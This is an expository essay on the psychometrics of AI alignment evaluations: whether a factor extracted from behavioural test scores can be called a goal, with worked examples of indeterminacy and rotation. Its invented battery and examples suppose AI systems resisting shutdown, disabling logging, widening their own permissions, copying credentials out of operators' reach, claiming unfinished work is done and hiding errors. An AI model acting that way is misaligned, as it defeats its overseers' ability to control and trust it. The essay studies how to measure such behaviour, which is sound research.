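# When a statistical factor in AI behaviour may be called a goal

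## What a factor is, what a goal is, and the gap between them

Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods that account for the correlations among many measured variables by positing a smaller number of unobserved variables, called factors. The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced it in 1904 in his work on intelligence, and psychologists later used it to build theories of general intelligence and personality. Researchers have recently applied the same methods to AI. They give many language models a battery of behavioural tests, find that the scores correlate, and summarise them in one or a few numbers per model. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), for example, presents a "general alignment factor" across 24 models.

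A factor is a term in an equation about a population of systems, whereas a goal concerns what a single system does and for what purpose. Suppose the systems that resist being shut down also tend to switch off the tools that record their actions. Many people will say that a drive to keep running lies behind both. That may be true, but showing that a factor reflects a goal takes several kinds of evidence, and a correlation matrix supplies very little of it.

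### From scores to factors

The analysis starts from a table with one row for each AI system and one column for each test. An entry might be the share of trials in which the system showed the behaviour. The analyst standardises each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so a score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average of the systems tested. The correlation between two tests is the average product of their standardised scores. It is near 1 when systems that score high on one test also score high on the other, and near 0 when there is no such tendency.

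The factor model is a hypothesis about where these correlations come from. Psychometricians, the specialists in psychological measurement, write it as

x = Λf + e

For one system, x lists the standardised test scores, f lists the factor scores (the system's values on the unobserved variables), and e lists the errors, one for each test. The matrix Λ holds the loadings, which are the weights that link tests to factors. It is the same for every system. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies this equation to language-model benchmarks, changing only one letter.

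The model assumes that the errors, e, are uncorrelated with the factors and with one another, so two tests can correlate only through the factors. If the factors are also uncorrelated with one another and each has a variance of 1, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings, summed over the factors. To fit the model, the analyst looks for loadings that reproduce the observed correlations, then uses those loadings to estimate each system's factor scores, f, which nobody observes directly.

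For example, an invented battery has six tests in two groups, A and B, and a higher score always means more of the behaviour. Across a large set of systems, any two tests correlate at .52 if they are in the same group and at .20 if they are in different groups.

| Test | Behaviour | Loading on first factor | Loading on second factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Resisting a shutdown instruction | .6 | .4 |
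| A2 | Switching off a logging tool | .6 | .4 |
| A3 | Widening its own permissions | .6 | .4 |
| B1 | Claiming unfinished work is done | .6 | −.4 |
| B2 | Endorsing a user's false statement | .6 | −.4 |
| B3 | Hiding an error | .6 | −.4 |

The loadings in the table reproduce all fifteen correlations exactly. Within a group, .6 × .6 plus .4 × .4 gives .36 + .16 = .52. Across the groups the second product turns negative, and .36 − .16 gives .20. The two factors account for 52 per cent of the variance of each test and leave 48 per cent to the errors. A single factor cannot do the job. With equal loadings on all six tests, its best compromise implies a correlation of about .33 for every pair, too low within the groups and too high between them. (Other pairs of factors fit these data just as well as the pair in the table, which will matter a good deal once somebody wants to give the factors names.)

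If a system scores one standard deviation above average on the three A tests and exactly average on the three B tests, the usual regression method estimates its factor scores at .68 on the first factor and .83 on the second. The factor scores themselves are unobserved, and the six test scores used to estimate them all contain error.

A principal component comes from the same correlation matrix as a factor and looks similar on the page, but it is a different kind of object. It is a weighted sum of the observed scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of their variance as possible. In the invented battery, the first component weights all six tests equally and captures 44 per cent of the variance. The second contrasts group A with group B and captures 24 per cent. The system in the last paragraph has a standardised score of .75 on the first component, calculated directly by adding its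 six scores and rescaling the total.

Kearns describes principal component analysis as what remains of the factor model when e is zero, so that all variance counts as common variance. If one test has a confusing prompt that trips up some systems, the factor model can separate the resulting error from the common variance, but the component absorbs it. Borsboom (2006), in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, calls a component "a conveniently weighted sumscore". It depends on the test scores as an exam total depends on the marks for each question, so it cannot be their cause. Anyone who wants to say that an unobserved trait produces the scores needs at least a model that includes such a trait. Much of the AI work, including *Pressure Reveals Character*, nevertheless uses components, and calling them "factors" claims more than the calculation supports.

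### Four claims that sound alike

Borsboom's main example comes from personality research. Psychologists ran principal component analyses on large numbers of questionnaire scores and kept finding five components, the "Big Five". Some then described these as biologically based tendencies with causal powers. When other analyses tested a five-factor model directly and it fitted badly, a group of leading personality researchers concluded that the test of fit was at fault. They already treated the five traits as things known to exist and used them to check the statistics.

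Reification means treating a statistical summary as a thing that exists and acts, without evidence beyond the summary. The textbook chapter *Constructs and Latent Variables in Psychometrics* describes the general mistake as confusing the tools of an investigation with the phenomena under study, with IQ and intelligence as the familiar example. A claim can be a reification even if the thing it describes exists. There may well be five biological tendencies, or a drive to keep running, but a statistical summary alone is not enough reason to conclude that there are.

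With AI systems the slide usually passes through four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest is the *summary claim* that the factor compactly describes the correlations in this battery. It is true of the invented battery by construction, since two factors with loadings of .6 and ±.4 reproduce all fifteen correlations exactly. The claim does not extend to a seventh test or to the systems that developers will release next year.

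The *disposition claim* holds that a system's factor score predicts its behaviour outside the battery. If the claim holds for the first factor, systems with high scores on it will more often show behaviours that the battery did not test, such as copying credentials to a place where the operator cannot revoke them, than systems with low scores. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) offers evidence of this sort. The paper fits the first principal component on all but one of its alignment evaluations, uses the resulting scores to predict how the systems did on the one left out, and reports that the predictions succeeded. It calls the pattern consistent with the hypothesis that shared behavioural tendencies partly drive the evaluation results, but does not claim to have found what drives them.

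The next claim is the *common-cause claim*, that something in the systems produces the correlated behaviours, so changing it changes them together. If the factor model is read causally, lowering a system's position on the first factor by one standard deviation should lower its expected score on each of the six tests by .6 of a standard deviation. A developer who found the cause and weakened it would make both false reports of finished work and resistance to shutdown rarer, without training against either. If the developer instead trains a system to accept shutdown and the other five behaviours don't change, then either the training missed the common cause or there isn't one.

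*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports an exploratory factor analysis of models' responses to harmful requests. The analysis found one dominant dimension, with an eigenvalue ratio of 7.37 (an eigenvalue measures how much variance a dimension captures). From this the paper infers that models refuse different kinds of harm "primarily through a shared mechanism", rather than through a separate safety circuit for each topic. The ratio doesn't establish this, because the same dominant dimension would appear if every model had a separate circuit for each topic and developers who trained hard against one harm trained hard against all of them. The inference may well be right, but the stronger evidence for it is the interpretability work the paper also cites, which traces refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activity.

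The strongest claim is the *goal claim*, which is that the cause works by directing the system's actions towards an outcome, with the means adjusted to circumstances. If the outcome behind group A is that the system keeps running, we can make predictions that the loadings alone could not give us. If the tester makes it clear to the system that nobody reads the logs, switching off the logging tool no longer serves the outcome, so the behaviour should fade. If the tester blocks the permission settings, the system should try another route. If obeying a shutdown instruction leads to a prompt restart, while resisting leads to permanent deletion, the system should obey.

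Behaviours that serve the same goal can correlate negatively, which makes it harder to infer goals from positive correlations. This can happen when all three A behaviours are available in a single episode and any one of them is enough to keep the system running. A system that has already blocked the shutdown then has no further use for wider permissions. A general habit of interfering with controls would keep the correlations positive even in such episodes.

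Group B can be treated the same way. If the outcome is the user's approval, we would expect a system to hide errors the user will never find and admit those the user is certain to find. A system that only had a habit of writing cheerful reports would not distinguish between the two.

### What "goal" can mean

So far, "goal" has meant an outcome towards which a system directs its actions. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what it takes for a system to do this, and the evidence needed to show that a system has a goal depends on which account one accepts.

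On one account, a system has a goal when it internally represents an outcome and that representation selects its actions. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, call approaches of this kind mechanistic, because they take goals to be distinct internal states that a researcher can find by examining the system's workings. The researcher must find a state that carries information about the outcome and show that the state affects what the system does, for instance by altering it and checking that the system moves towards something else. The second step is needed because a system may represent the locations of many things that it never moves towards.

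The other account comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that attributing beliefs and goals to something is right to the extent that doing so helps to predict its behaviour. He called this way of treating a system the intentional stance. On his view, the attribution doesn't require any further fact about the system's machinery, but it does require a real pattern in the system's behaviour. In a passage that *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) quotes, Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything humans do from physics alone. He argues that if they never saw humans as having beliefs and desires, they would still be missing "something perfectly objective", namely patterns in human behaviour that show up only from the intentional stance. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) makes his position sound more permissive than it is by summing it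 up as roughly the view that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure based on Dennett's idea. Its example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right. The researcher picks a candidate utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each outcome, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For each level of success the mouse could attain, the researcher works out the most random behaviour that achieves it and uses that as a prediction of what the mouse will do. Choosing the most random behaviour avoids assuming anything about the mouse except that it pursues cheese with that level of competence. The measure is the accuracy of the best prediction, in average log-probability, minus the accuracy of a blind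 guess. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction scores −0.50 and a blind guess scores −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets 0.69. A mouse that wanders at random gets 0, as does any system whose actions cannot affect the outcome.

Suppose a mouse always turns left. It gets a perfect 0.69 if it is tested only with the cheese on the left. The same mouse scores 0 when the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, as the example requires. A battery that tests each behaviour in one fixed set-up is like the grid with the cheese always on the left. It may measure very reliably how often a system turns left, but its results can't show whether the system has a taste for cheese or a habit of turning left.

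Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, find the same problem in research on deception. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then run out and play. It may be trying to give its owner a false belief, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. They suggest looking at what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it carries on regardless, conditioning is the better explanation. They draw the same distinction for AI systems, between a conditioned response to a cue and an action taken because of its effect on somebody's mind. They think this distinction is hard at best to draw for current language models, and may be impossible in some cases. Hiding an error, B3 in the invented battery, presents the same difficulty.

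Experiments can vary the circumstances, though. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model moved through grid mazes towards a target square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key in every run. With the door removed and the key left in place, it still picked up the now useless key in 17 per cent of runs. We would expect the drop from 100 to 17 per cent if the model was pursuing the target. The remaining 17 per cent look more like a tendency to pick up keys regardless of whether they are useful, which could not have been detected if the door had always been in place.

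Both accounts have difficulties. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that when there is no cheese in the grid, every path is equally good, so random wandering cannot be distinguished from optimal pursuit. They also ask how finely to describe a goal, since the mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. For group A the candidates might be "keep running", "finish the current task" and "avoid interruptions", and all three predict the same high scores on the battery. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure. That seems too strong, at least for the cases that matter here, because some of these candidates predict different behaviour in other situations. For example, a system that aims only to finish its task has no reason to resist a shutdown that comes after the task is done. Where no available test separates two candidates, it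 is more honest to name the coarser one.

Arghal and colleagues give two more reasons not to infer a system's goals from its behaviour alone. A system can fail at something because it lacks the ability, and the failure then looks like indifference. A system with a goal that its developers never intended may also behave well during a test because doing so serves that goal. For these reasons, they also probe the model's internal activity for information about the goal.

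A factor score can predict credential-copying, but this is not the kind of predictive success that Dennett requires for attributing a goal. The score predicts how much more often one system will do something than other systems do, whereas attributing a goal to a system predicts which action it will take in a given situation and how that action will change when the situation changes. To compute MacDermott and colleagues' measure, one must first specify a candidate outcome. A factor score of .68 does not identify one, so the person who reads the table has to supply the description "keep running".

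### Only differences count

The most basic reason for caution comes from *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, in which Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) argue that factor models of intelligence relate differences between people to other differences between people. These models support the statement that Einstein scored higher than John because he was more intelligent than John. They do not explain how Einstein's mind produced any particular answer, however often the results are replicated. Their success therefore does not support the common claim that Einstein could not have made his discoveries without his extraordinary intelligence. Applying a finding about differences in a population to the inner workings of one member is an example of the fallacy of division.

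Everyone knows that raising a person's height has the same effect on reach as a difference in height between people. Someone in platform shoes can reach the same upper shelf as a taller person. For a psychological factor, somebody has to show that changes within a person have the same effect as differences between people. The same is true of a factor in AI behaviour, but a developer can retrain a copy of a system and compare it with the original, which nobody can do with a person.

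In a later comment, *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), Borsboom applies the point to a single score. He writes that if John has a score of 1 on a normally distributed intelligence factor, that means only that 84 per cent of the population are below him. John's score would fall to 0 if he became less intelligent, or if he stayed the same and the average of everybody else rose by one standard deviation. If everyone else died, Borsboom argues, the term "g-factor" would no longer refer to anything. Weinberger, his opponent in the exchange, holds that a factor which causes anything in a population must also cause something in at least one of its members. Borsboom replies that a purely between-person reading is logically possible, though he admits that he finds it unsatisfying and that nobody searching for "genes for intelligence" can mean it.

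The same applies to the battery. A system scores 1 on the first factor. Over the following year, developers release many new systems that show more of all six behaviours, and the average rises by one standard deviation. The old system scores 0 on the new scale, although its weights have not changed. If it had a goal before, it still has that goal. The only AI system in existence could also have a goal, even though there would be no factor scores at all.

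Two simple cases show that factors and goals can come apart completely, in either direction.

In the first, every system in the sample has an equally strong goal of continuing to run. All of them resist shutdown in about nine trials out of ten, and the same goes for the other A tests. The remaining differences between systems are noise, so the correlations are close to zero and no factor emerges. The shared goal affects only the column averages, which the analyst subtracted at the start. If all the scores on a test are identical, its correlations with other tests can't even be computed. *Pressure Reveals Character* had to drop 27 test scenarios because every model had received the same score on them. That was a reasonable step, and nothing suggests that a goal lay behind those identical scores. But if all current systems had picked up an unwanted goal from similar training, it would be the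 kind of goal this analysis is least able to find.

In the second case there is a clear factor structure but no goal. Suppose that half the systems went through a training stage that rewarded finished-looking reports, that this stage raised a system's average on each B test by 1.44 standard deviations, and that the B tests have nothing else in common. The B tests will then correlate with one another at .52. Suppose a second stage, practice on long command-line jobs, did the same for the A tests through a habit of clearing away whatever interrupts the work. Half the systems went through this stage too, and 69 per cent of those that had one stage also had the other. The correlations between A tests and B tests will then be .20. Two training stages, together with firms' choices about which to use, therefore reproduce all the correlations in the invented battery to two decimal places.

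Real cases are less tidy, but Kearns gives reasons to expect something similar. Developers may release only the systems that did well in internal tests, and the set of available systems changes quickly, so it is doubtful that language models form a "population" in the statistical sense. Model size also affects nearly every score. In an analysis of 4,395 language models on 19 reasoning tasks, Kearns found a dominant factor that seemed to reflect model size, which is not a goal, and the factor disappeared once the analysis accounted for size.

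A strong correlation in each group also doesn't mean that any one system combines the two patterns. *Averting the Next Credibility Crisis in Psychological Science* warns of this misreading in psychology, where one link in a model may come from one set of people and another link from quite different people. Similarly, the A correlations may come mostly from one developer's systems and the B correlations from another's.

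The account of the two training stages also leaves the common-cause claim open. The stage that rewarded finished-looking reports is certainly a cause of the differences in group B, but it acted from outside the systems, before anyone tested them. It could have produced the same correlations of .52 in either of two ways. It may have left each system with one general tendency to please, so that weakening this tendency would reduce all three behaviours. Or it may have left three separate habits, acquired together, so that a developer could remove any one of them and the other two would stay.

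## Checking how far the data fix the factor's scores

Researchers who call a factor a goal will want to compare how much of it different systems have. This requires factor scores, which the factor model does not fully determine. The scores remain partly undetermined even when the analyst knows the loadings exactly, the model reproduces every correlation, and the choice of axes (the separate problem of rotation) is settled. Psychometricians call this factor indeterminacy.

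The gap arises because there are more unknowns than equations, as Group A of the invented battery shows when analysed alone. Its three tests all correlate at .52, so one factor with a loading of .72 (the square root of .52) on each test reproduces the correlations exactly. Each system then has three observed scores and four unobserved values, which are the factor score and one error per test. Three equations cannot determine four unknowns. A fourth test would add another equation but also another error, so there would still be one equation too few, however many tests were added. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, traces this argument to the statistician E. B. Wilson and corrects two common misunderstandings. Indeterminacy affects confirmatory analyses, which test a structure chosen beforehand, as well as exploratory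 ones, and researchers do not avoid it by interpreting the loadings without computing scores.

### Building a second set of scores

The regression estimate, f̂, is the weighted sum of the test scores that correlates most highly with the factor. If that correlation is ρ, then ρ² is both the share of the factor's variance that the tests determine and the variance of f̂. The model requires factor scores to have a variance of 1, so the estimates vary too little to be factor scores themselves. Another component must supply the remaining variance, 1 − ρ².

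Any standardised variable that is uncorrelated with all the tests will do. Toss a coin for each system, and let s be +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Across a large population of systems, s has an average of 0, a variance of 1 and no correlation with any test. Now define

f′ = f̂ + √(1 − ρ²) · s

The variance of f′ is ρ² + (1 − ρ²), which is 1. The coin tosses add nothing to its correlation with any test, so its correlation with each test equals that test's loading. Subtracting f′ times the loading from each test score gives a new set of errors. These errors are uncorrelated with f′ and with one another, because their correlations depend only on the loadings and the test correlations, which haven't changed. So f′ meets all of the factor model's conditions for a factor.

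Turn every coin over, and the result is another set that meets the same conditions:

f″ = f̂ − √(1 − ρ²) · s

The two sets share f̂, which contributes ρ² to their correlation. Their coin parts are exact opposites and contribute −(1 − ρ²). The correlation between the sets is therefore

ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1

In 1955 the psychometrician Louis Guttman proposed an index of indeterminacy for factor scores. It is the lowest possible correlation between two sets of scores for the same factor that are both consistent with the data. In Peeters's geometric description, all the factors consistent with the data lie on a cone around the regression estimate, and the index is the cosine of the angle between two factors on opposite sides of the cone.

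With a single factor, ρ² follows directly from the loadings:

ρ² = S / (1 + S), where S is the sum over the tests of λ² / (1 − λ²)

Each term is the variance that a test shares with the factor, divided by the test's error variance. The last column of the table gives the chance that two systems picked at random come in the same order in the two most different sets of scores, assuming the scores are normally distributed.

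| Tests | S | ρ² | Minimum correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tests, loadings of .5 | 1.00 | .50 | 0 | 50% |
| Group A, three tests, loadings of .72 | 3.25 | .76 | .53 | 68% |
| Thirty-six tests, loadings of .6 | 20.25 | .95 | .91 | 86% |

With three tests loading .5, the regression estimate correlates at .71 with the factor, which many researchers would consider respectable. Yet two uncorrelated sets of scores can both fit perfectly. Ward (1986), in *Factor Indeterminacy in Generalizability Theory*, gets the same result with two tests that correlate at one third. Ward also shows that when the loadings are equal, ρ² is the reliability of the total score, and the minimum correlation is that reliability minus the proportion of the total's variance due to error. A reliability of .76 sounds better than a minimum correlation of .53, but the same three tests can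 have both.

In the full invented battery, where each test has an error variance of .48, ρ² is .82 for the first factor and .67 for the second. The minimum correlations are .64 and .33. Readers would probably most like to interpret the second factor, which contrasts interference with controls against false reporting, but the data fix its scores much less tightly than those of the first.

### What this does to a ranking

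Suppose system P scores 1 on each of the three A tests and system Q scores .5 on each. Using group A alone, the regression estimates are 1.06 for P and .53 for Q. The coin part adds .49 for heads and subtracts .49 for tails. If the coin came up tails for P and heads for Q, their factor scores are .58 and 1.02, and Q has more of the supposed drive to keep running. If all the coins are turned over, the scores are 1.55 and .05, and P has far more of it. Both sets of scores are equally consistent with the test results and the loadings.

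A coin toss is no part of a drive to keep running, but we know that because we know about coins. The factor model has no condition that excludes coin tosses, and it would equally allow a real property of the systems that the battery did not measure.

That possibility matters when someone asks what else the factor correlates with. Suppose the rate at which systems copy credentials is uncorrelated with all three tests with loadings of .5. If the standardised rate replaces the coin, the resulting factor scores fit the tests perfectly and correlate at .71 with credential-copying. If its sign is reversed, the scores fit just as well but correlate at −.71. Whether high scorers look dangerous or safe then depends on which of these admissible factors is chosen, even though the test scores don't predict credential-copying. A forecast therefore has to use the regression estimate or the raw test scores,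 which are the same for everyone who analyses the data.

### Component scores

Component scores do not have this problem, because they are calculated from the test scores alone. The first component of group A is an equally weighted total of the three tests. On a standardised scale, P scores 1.21 and Q scores .61, and a coin toss cannot change either number.

However, component scores describe only the test scores. If an author treats them as measurements of an unobserved drive, the indeterminacy remains in full. The component of group A is f̂ on a different scale, so its correlation with the factor is .87, and the factor could still be either of two variables that correlate at only .53. The component scores in *Pressure Reveals Character* are exact only as descriptions of the test scores.

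Some psychometricians think that factor analysis never gives researchers anything beyond the total. Steiger's *Factor Analysis in the 1980’s and the 1990’s* (1994) sets out both sides. Supporters of factor analysis say that factors "go beyond the test space", so they can reveal causes that no weighted sum of tests could contain. Opponents reply that the part of the factor beyond the tests is exactly the arbitrary part. In Steiger's words, "Discovering a factor pattern is not the same as discovering a factor." The opponents seem right about what a single analysis can establish, but their argument does not rule out unobserved causes.

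### A dispute that keeps coming back

In a 1928 review of *The Abilities of Man*, in which Spearman set out his theory of general intelligence, or g, Wilson pointed out that several different variables could serve equally well as g. Spearman suggested in 1929 that adding a single test with no error variance would remove the indeterminacy. Such a test would measure g perfectly, so nobody would need factor analysis to find g. *Extending the debate between Spearman and Wilson 1929* (Beauducel and Hilger, 2014) quotes Wilson's reply that in that case "we may throw away all our scaffolding" and identify the factor with the test.

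In the 1930s the mathematician H. T. H. Piaggio separated g into a part that the tests determine and a part that they do not, and showed that the undetermined part vanishes as the number of tests grows without limit. Steiger (1979), in *Factor Indeterminacy in the 1930’s and the 1970’s Some Interesting Parallels*, describes how psychologists largely forgot this early discussion while analyses with several factors were becoming popular, and how the same arguments reappeared forty years later.

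Guttman's 1955 paper extended the mathematics to several correlated factors, and Peter Schönemann revived the subject in the early 1970s. One of Schönemann's results, which Ward applies to a single factor, covers the factor and the errors together. If two sets of scores differ as much as possible overall, the average correlation between their matching parts is (n − 1)/(n + 1) for n tests, whatever the loadings. With three tests, the average is one half. In group A, the correlation is .53 for the factor and .49 for each error. Stronger loadings would fix the factor more tightly and the errors less tightly, because the average would stay the same.

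McDonald (1974), in *The Measurement of Factor Indeterminacy*, thought that these conclusions rested on a mistake about what a factor is. He held that factors are unobservable and "uniquely defined but numerically indeterminate". On his view, each system has one value on the factor, and the tests estimate it imperfectly. He therefore rejected Guttman's index and wanted to return to the older measures, which describe how well the tests predict the factor and which he thought gave no cause for alarm.

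Both indices are computed from the same ρ, so the disagreement is about interpretation. McDonald's reading is natural if there is already good reason to think that the tests respond to one thing in the systems. Someone arguing from a factor to a goal can't assume this at the outset. Until other evidence supports it, quoting 2ρ² − 1 is more honest, because it shows how different two variables could be when both qualify as the factor.

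The statistician David Bartholomew proposed in the 1980s that the indeterminacy of factor scores was ordinary uncertainty. Given the test scores, the factor score has a probability distribution, and the analyst should report its spread. Maraun (1996) disagreed in *Metaphor Taken as Math*. Maraun argued that the only criterion for calling a variable X a common factor of the tests Y is that X satisfies the model's equations, and infinitely many variables do. On this view, the idea of one hidden entity with an uncertain value comes from metaphors about factors, not from the model. Peeters recommends reporting the spread but agrees with Maraun on the main point. The centre of the distribution is the regression estimate, which does not itself meet the model's requirements for a factor, and a wide distribution leaves plausible alternatives that give the same system very different scores.

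In one reply to Maraun, McDonald argued that if indeterminacy were enough to discard the factor model, most of the technology of psychological measurement would have to be discarded too, including the item response models used to score large examinations. He thought psychologists could avoid this by treating the *behaviour domain* as the foundation of the theory. A behaviour domain is the whole collection of possible tests that would count as measuring the same thing. The battery is a sample from the domain, and the factor is what all the tests in the domain have in common, so a longer battery approximates the factor more closely. McDonald conceded that this demands clearer concepts than researchers usually have.

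Steiger had already criticised defences of this kind in 1994, complaining that their advocates never explained how to define the infinite domain without circularity. It is circular to define the domain as all the tests of the factor and then define the factor by the domain. He also thought it nearly certain that new tests added to a real battery would fail to fit the old factors. Even when a larger battery does confirm the old factors, it fixes their scores only as far as its own tests allow.

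Researchers who test AI systems can answer the circularity charge better than psychologists could. They can write a program that generates shutdown scenarios from a stated list of tools, instructions, stakes and levels of oversight, and publish it before they run any factor analysis. The program defines the domain without mentioning a factor, so researchers can then test whether a single factor fits new scenarios from it. But the domain includes only scenarios the program can generate, and a factor found there might reflect how the program words its instructions.

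More recent contributions mostly draw attention to the problem. *Factor Indeterminacy as Metrological Uncertainty* (2019) compares indeterminacy with the uncertainty that physical scientists report with every measurement, and argues that psychologists should quantify it and try to reduce it. In the paper's account, indeterminacy weakens the link between a factor and the concept it is supposed to represent, which casts doubt on whether that concept has been measured at all. Waller (2023), in *Breaking Our Silence on Factor Score Indeterminacy*, notes that few factor analysis textbooks mention the issue, almost a century after Wilson raised it, and supplies software that generates alternative sets of factor scores from an existing set.

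### What more tests can cure

Peeters proves that the indeterminacy of a factor's scores disappears as the number of tests goes to infinity, provided that the number of factors stays finite, the number of tests of each factor grows in proportion, and their loadings do not approach zero. Adding tests to a finite battery can still reduce the indeterminacy greatly. At loadings of .5, a ρ² of .80 requires twelve tests and a ρ² of .90 requires twenty-seven. At loadings of .6, eight and sixteen tests respectively are enough. Ward's rule of thumb for questionnaires, at least six to eight items per scale and preferably more, is modest by comparison.

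A researcher can also get a high ρ² by using near-identical items, but learns little from it. Suppose somebody rewrites A1, the shutdown instruction, in twelve slightly different ways, and the twelve versions correlate at .90 with one another. A single factor then has a ρ² of .99 and a minimum correlation of .98. The data fix the scores almost completely, but the scores measure resistance to only one kind of shutdown instruction, and it is still unknown whether that resistance has anything to do with switching off logs.

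*Psychology 405* (Revelle, 2020), a set of lecture slides, extracts four factors from nine ability tests associated with the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Only one test has a sizeable loading on one of these factors, and the solution leaves that test an error variance of .005. The factor is little more than the part of that test that the general factor does not cover, which is very nearly the situation Wilson described in 1929. Its minimum correlation looks excellent at .82, while those of two other factors, each based on several tests, are .36 and .41.

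Even a long and varied battery of tests does not settle what the factor is. Thirty-six different tests of interference with controls, each with a loading of .6, would determine every system's score on the factor quite precisely, but group A could still be read as any of the rival goals or as a trained habit. Peeters points out more generally that a factor's meaning cannot strictly be inferred from the model's parameters.

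Theory about the subject does not settle the scores either. *Indeterminacy problems and the interpretation of factor analysis results* (1978) separates doubts about the parameters, such as the number of factors and the loadings, from doubts about the factors themselves. Strong theory can partly overcome the doubts about parameters, but the factors remain indeterminate even when the parameters are known.

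### What to compute and report

A paper that ranks AI systems by a factor should give ρ² and the minimum correlation, 2ρ² − 1, for every factor it interprets. Common software already prints both. For a three-factor solution of Thurstone's tests, the output on Revelle's slides lists ρ² values of .93, .85 and .82 and minimum correlations of .86, .71 and .63. *How does the elimination of group mean-differences affect factor score determinacy?* (2023) proposes that the scores should share at least 50 per cent of their variance with the factor, and calls 80 or 90 per cent more reasonable. Fifty per cent is far too lenient for a ranking, because it permits a minimum correlation of zero. At 80 per cent the minimum is .60, and at 90 per cent it is .80.

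*Bias of determinacy coefficients in confirmatory factor analysis based on categorical variables* (2023) treats the determinacy coefficient computed from fitted loadings as a proxy for the correlation between the actual scores and the factor, and this proxy can mislead when the factor model fits badly. The report should therefore give the model's fit and the number of systems alongside ρ². Indeterminacy is not a sampling problem, as Steiger stresses, and would persist with a million systems, but a study of two dozen systems also estimates its loadings poorly. Repeating the analysis on random resamples of the systems gives a range for 2ρ² − 1, which may well be wide.

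Each system's score also needs an interval. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 × √(1 − ρ²) on either side of the regression estimate. For group A that distance is .95, so P's interval runs from .11 to 2.01 and Q's from −.42 to 1.48. An author who wants to rank P above Q should show how often P still scores higher in alternative sets of scores, which software such as Waller's can generate. If the order often reverses, the author can still publish the component scores, labelled as weighted totals of the behaviours in the battery.

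## Checking whether the factor survives rotation

The first table of the invented battery has a general factor, which raises all six behaviours, and a second factor, which contrasts interfering with controls and false reporting. Other pairs of factors reproduce the same fifteen correlations exactly but suggest quite different accounts of what the systems are pursuing. Psychometricians call the move from one pair to another rotation, because it turns the axes used to describe the tests. Rotation changes the loadings themselves, unlike indeterminacy, which allows different scores for a factor whose loadings are fixed.

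The algebra is short. If the factors are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, the factor model implies the correlation matrix

R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

where Λᵀ is Λ with its rows and columns swapped, and Ψ holds the error variances on its diagonal. Let T be any orthogonal matrix, which means that TTᵀ = I, the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by T turns the axes while keeping them at right angles, and may also reverse one. Replacing Λ with ΛT gives

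(ΛT)(ΛT)ᵀ + Ψ = ΛTTᵀΛᵀ + Ψ = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ = R

Rotation replaces the loading matrix Λ with ΛT, where T is an orthogonal matrix, and the factors f with Tᵀf. The new factors are also uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. Since ΛT times Tᵀf equals Λf, every test score has the same common part and the same error as before. No test of fit based on the correlations can therefore favour Λ over ΛT, however many systems the researcher adds.

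The axes need not stay at right angles either. For any invertible matrix M, the loadings ΛM and factors M⁻¹f give the same scores as Λ and f, though the new factors may be correlated. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) face this ambiguity when they model benchmark scores in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. They note that the common mathematical fix, forcing the factors to be uncorrelated, typically produces uninterpretable factors.

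### One goal or two

Here are three forms of the invented battery. Each cell gives a test's loading on the first factor and then on the second.

| Form | A tests | B tests | Correlation between factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| General factor and contrast | .6, .4 | .6, −.4 | 0 |
| Two uncorrelated group factors | .71, .14 | .14, .71 | 0 |
| Two correlated group factors | .72, 0 | 0, .72 | .385 |

Rotating the axes of the first form by 45° and reversing the second axis gives the second form. An A test then has loadings of (.6 + .4)/√2 = .71 and (.6 − .4)/√2 = .14, and a B test has the same loadings in the opposite order. In the third form, each test loads .72 on one factor only, and the two factors correlate at .385. Two tests in the same group therefore correlate at .72 × .72 = .52, and two tests in different groups at .72 × .385 × .72 = .20.

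Someone inclined to talk about goals will read these three forms differently. The first looks like one drive, perhaps to escape human control, plus a difference in style between systems that disable things and systems that mislead people. The second looks like two drives, each of which slightly affects results on the other group's tests. The third also looks like two drives, but systems with more of one tend to have more of the other. The correlations are identical in all three cases, so we cannot use them to decide whether to speak of one goal or two.

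The third form can also lead back to a general factor, because an analyst can explain the correlation between the two group factors by positing a higher-order factor. If its loadings on the two group factors are equal, each must be .62, because .62 × .62 is about .385, the correlation between them. The higher-order factor's loading on each test is then .62 × .72 = .45, so it accounts for 20 per cent of the variance of each test, compared with 36 per cent for the general factor in the first form. The second form has no general factor. The strength of the general factor therefore depends heavily on which form the analyst prefers, not just on the AI systems.

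Even the .62 is partly an assumption, because only the product of the two loadings has to be .385. Loadings of 1 for group A and .385 for the other group would fit equally well, and would make the higher-order factor identical to the group A factor. An analyst needs at least three correlated group factors to determine their loadings on a higher-order factor from their correlations.

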